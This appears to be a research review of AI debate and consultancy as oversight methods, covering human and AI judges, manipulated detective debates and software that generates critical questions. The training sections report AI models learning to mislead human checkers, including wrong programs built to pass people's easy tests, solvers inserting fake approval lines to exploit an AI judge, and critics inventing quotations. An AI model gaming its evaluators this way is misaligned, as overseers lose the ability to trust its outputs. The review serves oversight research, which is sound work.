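In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 participants on ten scientific and technological subjects, including nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. No text was hidden from the judges, so their only disadvantage was knowing less about the subject. People judging debates read a finished transcript without asking questions, while people in the consultancy condition could question the AI.

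| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Read a debate, then a majority of three decided | 43.1% | 62.5% |
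| Read a debate, then three votes weighted by confidence decided | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the simple debate condition and the two kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. Among people who read a debate, 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way. In consultancy, the figures were 20% and 23%. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

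The 16-point gain is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. The 92 people in the debate condition started below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps partly through bad luck, which would have left them more room to improve. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than that of the 80 people in consultancy, but with groups this small, that gap could be due to chance.

One debater gave the judge a fact that questions about the form of the opposing argument would not have supplied. The debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and then gave up. The debater defending the false answer argued that nobody can ban something that does not exist. The reasoning is good, but the premise that there were no supersonic passenger aircraft is false. The other debater cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976.

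### Voting instead of training

Carro and colleagues formed the 72 voting groups afterwards by putting together the answers of three judges who had read the same debate but never met. In the weighted version, a more confident judge's vote counted for more. Confident judges were right more often. Across the debate and discussion conditions, judges were right 61% of the time after the debate, but 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

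A majority vote removes mistakes that judges make independently. If each judge is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right with probability:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 57.6%, the accuracy of people who read a debate, this comes to 61%. Seven such judges would reach 66%. Voting is an alternative to training each judge in critical questions, and it could be easier to introduce because it requires no training, only more people to read the same debate.

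Majority voting makes verdicts less accurate when most judges fall for the same misleading argument. If an argument fools 60% of individual judges, it will fool a majority of three about 65% of the time, and a majority of a larger jury even more often. Training may have an advantage here, because a good critical question might correct a mistake that most people share.

Using three judges triples the total judging time for every debate, while a training course takes time once and may slow down each verdict afterwards. A trial of critical questions should therefore compare trained judges with a group of untrained judges who vote, and give both the same total time. If three untrained people consistently did better than one trained person for the same effort, training would be hard to justify for that kind of debate.

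Discussion did not improve on the judges' separate verdicts. After reading a debate, small groups of people talked online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% when judges talked with two AI models, each assigned to defend one answer, but the increase could be due to chance.

### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues found that debate was less reliable when weaker AI models replaced the human judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Many of the models already knew the answers, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack.

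Earlier evidence is consistent with this. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, compared debate with letting AI judges answer directly. Carro and colleagues report that the study found little benefit from debate when the debaters had no extra information, and sometimes worse results than direct answering when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

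Carro and colleagues tested AI juries made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, telling some copies to start from a true belief about the subject and others from a false one. Increasing a jury from three copies to seven did not reliably help, and making three copies agree on an answer reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Both results are what one would expect if the copies made the same mistakes. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in juries of seven whose members came from several different models and were given different personas.

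AI judges sometimes do better than people. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Whether AI or human judges do better seems to depend on the model, the subject and what each judge already knows.

### What judges asked

Michael and colleagues published several exchanges they found instructive. One debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a Cold War story, sold weapons to two Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats. The judge asked one debater whether the "fat little Russian" in a quotation was Pashkov, and what an ambulance had to do with the plot. The judge asked the other debater to quote a whole conversation instead of extracts.

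Most of these were requests for information, not objections to an argument. Asking for the whole conversation served the same purpose as Walton's opinion question, because it could reveal that a debater had quoted misleadingly. The judge's confidence in the right answer fell from 50% to 30%, then rose to 60% and finally 99%. The judge was persuaded in the end because the evidence for the scapegoat plan came later in the story and the opponent had not disputed it.

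In regular feedback sessions, participants worked out better ways to question a consultant:

- Ask for more of the text around a particular quotation, giving its line number.
- Ask for passages from parts of the story the consultant has not mentioned, even at random.
- Describe how the story would go if the other answer were true, and ask the consultant to disprove it.
- Ask for evidence against the other answer, because a consultant asked for evidence in its favour can claim that there is none.

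Consultants learned how to respond in the same sessions. A dishonest consultant could say that no contrary evidence existed, or act cooperatively if the judge became suspicious. Judges in turn learned not to trust consultants just because they engaged with questions. A request for a random passage is harder to prepare for, but it works only when there is a text to quote and a way to verify the quotation.

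Asking more questions does not seem to make people more accurate. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Sam Bowman and others in which people chatted with an AI model before answering factual questions. Conversations averaged 4.5 turns when people answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. People were most accurate when they did not chat at all. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this does not show that asking questions made people less accurate. On questions about stories, the length of the conversation made no difference.

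Michael and colleagues found a practical benefit in letting judges speak. In early trials without judges' comments, debaters repeated arguments they had already dealt with, and nobody cleared up judges' basic confusions. These trials also had a different rule for ending a debate, so the comparison was not controlled. Questions can make a debate easier to follow even when they do not make the verdict more accurate, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

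### Feedback and practice

The judges in the first QuALITY experiment learned after every answer whether they were right. Their accuracy rose by only about four percentage points between their first ten questions and their last ten. The gain was similar whether or not they saw any arguments, so Parrish and colleagues could not tell whether judges had found a better strategy or got used to the task.

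Michael and colleagues' judges had much more help. They saw the correct answer after each debate, filled in a feedback form and reviewed mistakes together. The two best judges judged 36 human debates between them and were right every time, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. This suggests some people judge debates much better than others, though luck would account for part of the spread. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment could not show how much of the judges' skill came from it.

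Khan and colleagues trained 30 people, kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and explained their decisions best, and gave them no feedback during the main test. The 88% accuracy in debate therefore came from a selected and practised group. A trial of critical questions would need a comparison group selected in the same way and given the same practice and feedback, but not the list of questions. Otherwise, selection, practice or feedback could explain any improvement.

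## Experiments with AI arguments built or trained to mislead

Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues told their debaters to use fallacies. In 2026, Liu and colleagues deliberately wrote particular faults into debates and measured how many votes those faults won. Other teams have trained AI models to win a judge's approval and examined what the models learned to write.

### Detective debates with a fault added to one side

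Liu and colleagues based AI debates on four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. In another, a school's star quarterback goes missing before a big game. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most. Both had to keep to the facts of the story.

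For each story, the researchers generated one ordinary debate and 16 altered versions, making 68 debates. In each altered version, one side used anchoring (building its case around the facts in its opening speech), fallacies, jargon or extra length. The other side's speeches did not change.

Six AI models then judged every altered debate. The researchers kept a version only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new one. Every manipulation that people read had therefore already swayed at least one model, so more typical fallacious speeches might sway people less.

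Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the real culprit. Ordinary debates went to 72 participants and altered ones to 297. The first speaker received 67% of the votes when that speaker used a manipulation and 50% when the second speaker used one. On average, a manipulation shifted the vote towards the side that used it by half of this gap, or 8.6 percentage points.

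| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval | Judges who named the side and the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 8% |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 8% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 8% |
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 21% |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 11% |

Only the combined result is statistically significant. About 75 people saw each type of manipulation, too few to show that any one type works or that one works better than another. For fallacies, the best estimate is a shift of seven points, but the data are also consistent with no shift or a shift of 15 points.

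Some of the judges who were swayed may not have been wrong. The researchers lengthened speeches by giving the debater an additional supporting reason, so the longer speeches also had more substance. Their description of anchoring, which includes staying responsive to the opponent, would also fit a well-organised speech. The fallacies are a clearer case of sophistry than either length or anchoring.

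The opponent's rebuttal also replied to the ordinary version of the speech rather than the manipulated one, so nobody pointed out the fallacies or put the jargon into plain words. A live opponent could have done both, which might have reduced the shift. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of what happens when the opponent misses the fault, which is when a judge's own critical questions would matter most.

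Judges were right about 51% of the time in both ordinary and altered debates, which is close to guessing. The manipulations helped the true side as often as the false one, so they did not lower overall accuracy. If only the false side had used fallacies, a seven-point shift would have lowered accuracy by about seven points. Critical questions that completely cancelled the shift would have restored those seven points, but judges would still have been close to guessing.

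### Does recognising a manipulation protect the judge?

After the verdict, participants said whether they had noticed bias, which side seemed more biased and what kind of bias they noticed most. They reported bias in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the ordinary ones. Treating these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of only 0.17. In the altered debates, 88 judges (30%) named the manipulated side, and 33 (11%) also named the type of manipulation.

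The 88 people who correctly named the biased side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a bias may lead people to discount the argument. If so, a course in critical questions could protect judges by helping them recognise more faults.

This is uncertain because judges were asked about bias after they had voted. Of the 174 judges who had voted for the manipulated side, 24% later called it the more biased one, compared with 37% of the 123 who had voted against it. People may see a debater as biased because they have just rejected that debater, and this alone could produce the gap, even if nobody had recognised anything before voting. The ordinary debates, in which neither side used a manipulation, can help test this explanation. If judges of those debates also tended to call the side they had rejected biased, the gap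 would be poor evidence of protection.

Asking about bias before the verdict would fix the order, but the researchers left the question until last because it might make judges suspicious. Researchers could test this by asking half the judges before they vote and half afterwards, then comparing the two groups' verdicts.

Recognizing manipulation did not help judges decide which side was right, even if it does protect them from being manipulated. Judges who named the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. Those who also named the type of manipulation were right 39% of the time, against 53% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Half of the manipulated speeches defended the truth, so voting against the manipulator was no better than tossing a coin.

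Participants who said they were already familiar with the manipulation used in their debate were just as likely to follow it as those who were not. Participants rated their own familiarity, and people who have heard of hasty generalisation may never have practised finding it. Still, the result does not support courses that teach only the names of fallacies.

Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Weighting votes by confidence might therefore not help in debates like these, although it improved verdicts in Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates about science.

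The written explanations contain a little evidence about judges who questioned the reasoning for themselves. In the altered debates, nine of the 19 judges who pointed out a flaw in an argument (47%) voted for the manipulated side, compared with 64% of the 162 who mentioned neither a flaw nor a bias. The difference is encouraging, but it rests on very few judges, and they wrote their explanations after voting.

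### Physical evidence and speaking order

Liu and colleagues also sorted the explanations by the kind of evidence each judge relied on. Judges who mainly cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), and the others 46% (86 of 186). The researchers suggest that directing judges' attention to certain kinds of evidence might help them.

Most of this difference comes from one story. The thief in the necklace story wore pointed heels, which leave dents in a thick carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of the judges who were wrong had noticed that an innocent colonel's baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide a necklace. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the rest (63% were right, compared with 76%). Only three judges cited it in the remaining two stories,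 which were the hardest.

A general instruction to look for physical evidence would therefore have helped mainly with the necklace. Hastings's question for arguments from sign, whether something else would explain the sign better, might be more widely useful, because a man may own a baggy suit for many reasons but few things besides heels leave heel marks. Citing physical evidence also did not protect judges from manipulation, since those who cited it voted for the manipulated side 69% of the time.

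The study's largest effect was for speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater who accused the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, the two that judges found easiest. With only four stories, the effect of speaking order cannot be separated from the difficulty of the story.

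Experiments with an AI judge suggest the opposite. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that when debaters took turns, the clear advantage went to the second speaker, who could answer each argument and had the last word. Running every detective debate in both orders would show which pattern holds for people.

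### Training that rewards human approval

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a model could learn such tactics by itself in fairly ordinary training, and called the result unintended sophistry.

Researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about stories and one to write computer programs. Neither became much better at its task. The researchers then asked 45 people to check the models' answers, allowing three minutes for a story question and ten for a program. When the story model was trained with one reward model, the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. With another reward model, that share rose from 47% to 70%. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

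The trained story model selected or invented evidence, gave consistent but untrue accounts, and made subtle mistakes about causes. Critical questions about causes and sources are meant to expose some of these faults. The programming experiment suggests a risk in relying on predictable checks. People usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the training reward imitated them by requiring a program to pass two easy tests. The model learned to write wrong programs that passed people's tests and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

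The story results are weaker than they seemed in 2024. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the average length. The model therefore usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward.

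They repeated only one of the two story settings and none of the tests with people. When they put the cut-off stories back into their new version, accuracy fell sharply, but the model still did not gain reward while losing accuracy, so something besides the missing text contributed to the original result. The original researchers defended their design in a reply, arguing that real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source.

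The corrected results have mixed implications for AI debate. A debate judge often cannot check the source either, but a debater normally can, and one that knows the right answer may find it easier to argue honestly. Sophistry seems most likely to help when the debater does not know the answer and the judge cannot check it. The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this explained most of the effect.

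### What critics learn when they train against a judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training models to debate copies of themselves made AI judges four percentage points more accurate. They found no such gain from training consultants.

In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment with mathematics problems, a model trained without a critic quickly learned to exploit the AI judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or the critic, such as "The judge is convinced". By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Adding a critic, with a word limit, prevented this collapse. Accuracy during training peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, and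 it was sustained when there was a critic.

The critic did not become honest during training, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the judge rejected one. It correctly pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capital letters. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost performance.

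A judge could catch an invented quotation by asking Walton's opinion question, what the other side actually said, because the solution is in the transcript, but the weak judge did not look. Detecting this tactic, like detecting a straw man, takes only a quick comparison, so a list that reminds judges to make one is well suited to it.

In another trial, the solver had to write its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. This solver was less accurate than the one that wrote freely, and it later exploited the judge more severely. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format diverted the solver's effort from the mathematics.

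*Research update* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in debates about competition mathematics. As training went on, the solver gave more correct answers, but the weaker AI judge rejected more and more of them. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, such as "not sufficient as a proof". In a longer version of the debate, it agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

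These findings come from preliminary runs with a single random starting point, but they bear directly on critical questions. The critic complained that the argument was incomplete or that a step lacked support, which are legitimate forms of objection. Such a critic could easily win over a judge who treated any open question as a defeat. Walton and Godden's rule that some objections need evidence of their own would help if the judge applied it as strictly to the critic as to the solver.

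Wells and colleagues attribute the problem to the rules of the game, under which the critic gained only from rejection and always spoke last. They suggest penalizing critiques that the solver can show to be spurious and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether these changes would work or would only lead critics to use subtler tricks. Kenton and colleagues likewise expect training to produce judge hacking unless the designers restrict the players.

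An honest critic also has trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned to do so reasonably well. A second critic, trained to lead the judge to the right verdict, improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from or too hard to change. In either case, training would reward honesty sooner if the judge were better at assessing answers.

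### How much a better judge helps

Critical questions are meant to improve the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) examines what difference a better judge makes once training begins. Wang trained small models on school mathematics, without debate, in 12 pairings of model and judge, and rewarded them for answers that a fixed AI judge accepted as correct. The table shows the smallest model with three judges from one family, each set to accept 80% of correct answers at the start.

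| Judge's size (parameters) | Area under the curve at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |

The best judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. In one of these, a slightly larger model made no mistakes until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

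Across the 12 pairings, judges that discriminated better at the start tended to be fooled less by the end (correlation −0.69). Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance contradicted researchers' common assumption that the gap in ability between model and judge sets the speed of judge hacking, but 12 pairings were too few to settle the question. Judges of about the same size from different families also differed widely.

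If people behave similarly, teaching judges to discriminate better would limit how far debaters could exploit them, but not prevent it. It is far from certain that they do, because these judges were small models that gave a yes or no to a solution nobody had criticised. The judges also differed in overall ability, whereas a list of questions might improve a person's judgment only on the faults it covers.

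### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A false answer may also be harder to defend if the debater does not believe it. Carro and colleagues (2025) asked four AI models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same when the wording changed. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated both sides of the questions before an AI judge.

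All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed, which supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when another AI model compared single arguments without knowing which side the debater believed, it preferred the ones that went against the debater's beliefs. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to contain more evidence and examples.

A checklist that scores each speech for clarity, relevance and amount of evidence could therefore favour the debater who does not believe its own case. Critical questions would have to test whether the evidence supports the conclusion, since that debater may present more evidence. The result is tentative because the debate questions had no correct answers, all the judges were AI models, and a consistent answer is weak evidence that a model believes it.

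When given a description of a judge whose views conflicted with their own beliefs, the models often chose to argue for the judge's view. A debater that can guess what the judge thinks may therefore pick the answer that needs the least defence. Judges would then have to question arguments for conclusions they already like.

### The experiment nobody has reported

Liu and colleagues propose having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote, but they did not test this. None of the debate experiments with human judges, from Parrish and colleagues' in 2022 to the detective debates of 2026, compared judges given critical questions, a checklist or training in fallacies with judges given none of these.

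In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, some of the AI judges that gained nothing from debate had summarised the critic's reasoning instead of engaging with it. A person using a checklist could make a similar mistake, noting that a debater had answered a question without considering whether the answer was good.

A trial would also have to be large. Suppose fallacies shift votes by 7.1 points, as in the detective debates, and critical questions remove the shift completely. If each judge sees one debate, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this is roughly:

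*n* = 2 × 0.24 × (2.8 / 0.071)² ≈ 750

Here 0.24 is the variance of a vote that splits about 60 to 40, and 2.8 is the usual multiplier for 80% power at the 5% significance level. That makes about 1,500 judges, but Liu and colleagues had 76 for fallacies. If each person judged several debates, the experiment would need fewer people but just as many stories. Four stories are too few to separate the effect of a tactic from the peculiarities of a plot.

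Experiments with fixed debates would still not show how well critical questions work against debaters that adapt. Training a model against hundreds of human judges would be expensive, but Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, describe a cheaper substitute in which the debater writes several versions of a speech and keeps the one that works best. They found that choosing the best of about ten was enough to produce judge hacking in some cases. Researchers could use this method to select the false speeches that best mislead people who use critical questions, then test those speeches on new judges with the same list.

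## Software that generates and applies critical questions

Judges who have never studied argumentation theory could still use critical questions if software wrote them for each debate. The judges would not have to recognise a scheme or adapt a general question to a particular argument, but they would still have to assess the answers and would need some reason to trust the questions.

### Questions for real debates

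Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, set language models the task of writing the questions a listener should ask before accepting a given argument. A model that tries to rebut an argument may rely on outdated or invented facts. Calvo Figueras and Agerri reasoned that asking questions avoids this problem because it requires no outside knowledge.

Researchers tried two methods of generating critical questions about passages from political debates. In one, people filled in the blanks in Walton's templates. For example, an argument for raising the minimum wage led to a question about other ways to make the economy fairer. In the other, two language models wrote questions without templates. The templates mostly produced questions about how the premises are related, while the models tended to ask for evidence or definitions. Questions about definitions could fill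 a gap in Walton's lists, since he found no scheme that seems to fit equivocation.

Both methods needed a lot of human help. Calvo Figueras and Agerri had to correct the wording of 39% of the template questions. Only 28% of the models' questions were valid, according to *TriLLaMA at CQs-Gen 2025* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2025).

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) introduced a much larger test. It has 220 passages from sources that include the 2016 American presidential debates, the BBC programme *Moral Maze* and an online discussion of airline rules. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each of 4,976 questions one of three labels:

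- **Useful** (61%): the answer could challenge one of the arguments in the passage.
- **Unhelpful** (23%): the question is valid, but the answer is unlikely to challenge any of the arguments.
- **Invalid** (16%): the question cannot challenge any argument in the passage, for example because it is off topic, too general or about something the speaker never mentioned.

In one passage, a *Moral Maze* speaker argues that money did not go into industry because industry in the developed world was not profitable enough. A useful question is whether anything else could explain where the money went. The question "Does this argument support Socialist policies?" is invalid because the answer has no bearing on whether the speaker is right.

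The labels are partly a matter of opinion. When two annotators labelled the same questions, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Sound arguments can also prompt useful questions, and the benchmark does not record which arguments are sound. A high score therefore does not show that the questions would help a judge tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

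### The 2025 competition

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on this benchmark. Thirteen teams entered, and each system wrote three questions for each of 34 passages. A system's score was the percentage of its questions that were useful.

| System | Useful questions |
|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante | 67.6% |
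| COGNAC | 62.7% |
| StateCloud | 59.8% |
| DayDreamer | 58.8% |
| Organisers' better baseline | 52.9% |
| Organisers' weaker baseline | 44.1% |

A judge who received three questions from the winning system would get two useful ones on average. Each system wrote only 102 questions, so the gap between first and second place could easily be due to chance. The winner used GPT-4o, and current AI systems are much better, so they would probably score higher.

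Some of the bad questions could mislead a judge who trusted them, even though the software is meant to prevent false beliefs. For example, in one short passage Hillary Clinton explains why she opposed an agreement but does not name it, and many systems made up which agreement she meant.

Other questions were merely repetitive. Mahmud, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Mind_Matrix at CQs-Gen 2025*, give an example in which two of their system's three questions about a passage on airlines asked for specific data to support a claim. In the benchmark's own tests, about half the questions from one family of models followed two templates. One template asked what evidence the speaker had, which a debater could easily prepare for.

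Argumentation schemes helped somewhat. Three of the top four teams used them, but other teams found that they made no difference or made questions rigid. Using small models, Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025) found in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* that 56.5% of the selected questions were useful when the instructions included the schemes, compared with 57.7% when they didn't. Choosing from a mix of questions written with and without the schemes raised the figure to 62.4%. A list for human judges might likewise work best if it combined Walton's questions with others written for the particular debate.

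Choosing the best questions was harder than writing them. In another test, Favero and colleagues had one small model write eight questions per passage and a second model pick three. The second model's picks were useful 59.3% of the time, compared with 55.9% for random picks. Perfect picks would have reached 93.5%, so the first model had usually written three useful questions, but the second often did not pick them.

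Turkstra and colleagues had a similar problem. Their models classified 75% to 85% of the generated questions as useful, but people had confirmed only 44% as useful. The researchers suggest that the models' classifications reflected whether a question was about the same topic as the argument, but not whether it challenged the argument. Having two models debate which questions to keep did not help.

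### Identifying the scheme

The competition's dataset listed the schemes in each passage, but in a new debate, software that relies on schemes has to identify them itself. Feng and Hirst made one of the first attempts at this in 2011, using machine learning. Ten years later, according to Calvo Figueras and Agerri, Kondo and colleagues' language model was right only 27.5% of the time when choosing among seven categories, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

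That model was tiny by current standards, and researchers now use general-purpose models, which can follow a written description of each scheme. DayDreamer's system used GPT-4o-mini to fill in the scheme templates, but it did poorly with practical reasoning and expert opinion, two schemes that are likely to be common in AI debates. The competition's organisers took these poor results as a sign that the quality of the descriptions matters a lot.

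People also find some arguments hard to classify. Calvo Figueras and Agerri's two annotators dropped nine arguments because they could not see how the schemes assigned by earlier researchers fit. So there is not always a single correct answer for software to match, and the errors that matter most are those that lead to the wrong questions.

### Cross-examining a model

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, published in September 2026, automates the whole procedure. Its subject is moral dilemmas that have no clearly right answer. The procedure has four steps:

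1. A model decides what to do in a dilemma and justifies its decision.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme, usually from a list of 13, and rewrites its critical questions to fit the people and stakes in the dilemma without adding facts.
3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately score the answers for whether the claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. They also score the defence as a whole.

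The researchers tested nine models on 200 dilemmas. They ran the procedure separately on each model's reasoning before it decided and on its justification afterwards, except for GPT-5.4, where they could test only the justification because the reasoning was encrypted. A defence failed if it got the lowest score on any of the main criteria, and 18.2% of defences failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8% of the time and Llama 3.3 failed 50.6%, while the other seven models' failure rates ranged from 1.0% (GPT-5.4) to 12.8%.

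Almost no answers were irrelevant. Most failures happened because the model gave too little support for its claims. The poorly supported defences were about as long as the well-supported ones but used verbs such as "might" and "could" about 50% more often. Models rarely contradicted themselves; more often they weakened a claim after someone questioned it.

Weakening a claim can be the honest response to a good question, but the scoring could not distinguish justified concessions from evasive ones. If a debate judge rewarded firm answers, debaters would learn never to concede anything.

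The two AI judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people settled the other 352. This is a weaker check than it may seem, partly because two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. People reviewed only the disagreements, so they could not catch mistakes that both judges made. Both judges were also among the nine models tested and could have favoured their own defences, although GPT-5.4 found about as many failures as Claude did in one of Claude's weakest areas.

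The 89.6% figure covers only the scoring, not the choice of scheme. For every model, Claude assigned different schemes to the reasoning and the justification in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Some of these differences could come from Claude classifying similar arguments inconsistently. If the differences are real, questions about a debater's speech may miss the considerations that led the debater to its answer.

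The high scores are more worrying for debate than the failures. If a model can give an acceptable answer to nearly every critical question, even about a decision that reasonable people would dispute, an acceptable answer is weak evidence that the model is right.

### Judges who summarise instead of checking

Answers are more informative when the judge can test them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied this with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

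The table gives the gain from adding the critic, in points of macro-F1. Macro-F1 weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
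| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three judges clearly benefited, although the gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The last two did not benefit. When a critic was present, they checked less and tended to summarise the critic's output.

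Elasky and colleagues describe a success and a failure. In the successful case, a program had to build a tree from a given number of points so that the sizes of all its branches, including the whole tree, added up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program would accept a total of 3. The judge approved the program after trying the sample inputs without a critic, but rejected it after working through an example the critic supplied.

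In the failure, the program gave the wrong result when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly claimed in it that the program treated zero as a special case, and confidently dismissed the objection. A judge could fill in a list of critical questions in the same way, answering every question without really checking anything.

The three judges that benefited from the critic got better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones without becoming more distrustful overall. They approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A specific objection that the judge could test worked better than general advice to be careful. When Elasky and colleagues' instructions encouraged one judge to be sceptical, it rejected many more correct solutions without approving correspondingly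 fewer wrong ones.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged for the judges that had benefited, and letting the judge ask questions produced no significant gain in a preliminary trial. Kenton and colleagues found that a further reply did help during training, especially when the judge was weak. Questions might therefore be more valuable for discouraging bad arguments in training than for correcting a single verdict.

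These results may not apply to people. There were only five pairs of models, and in both unsuccessful pairs the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The judges may have gained nothing because they did not check, because the critic had little to offer, or both. A person might understand an objection to a program but lack the skill or patience to trace the code, and a judge who cannot read the story being debated may have nothing to check. Carro and colleagues also found that human and AI judges can respond differently to the same debates. To learn whether people check answers or merely summarise them, researchers would have to observe what judges do with each answer, such as whether they open a source that a debater cites.

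### People who used ready-made questions

In the most relevant test with people, by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4's research questions did not help people check its answers more accurately. Danry and colleagues had a better result with AI explanations framed as questions, but their system already had the correct answer about whether the reasoning was valid.

Elena Musi and colleagues built a chatbot that taught people to spot fallacies by showing them critical questions in a game. Calvo Figueras and Agerri report that its users became better at identifying fallacious arguments. The chatbot drew its questions from a database of 1,500 fact-checked news items, so this is evidence for carefully prepared questions, not for ones a model writes on the spot. People who learn to find more fallacies can also start seeing them where there are none.

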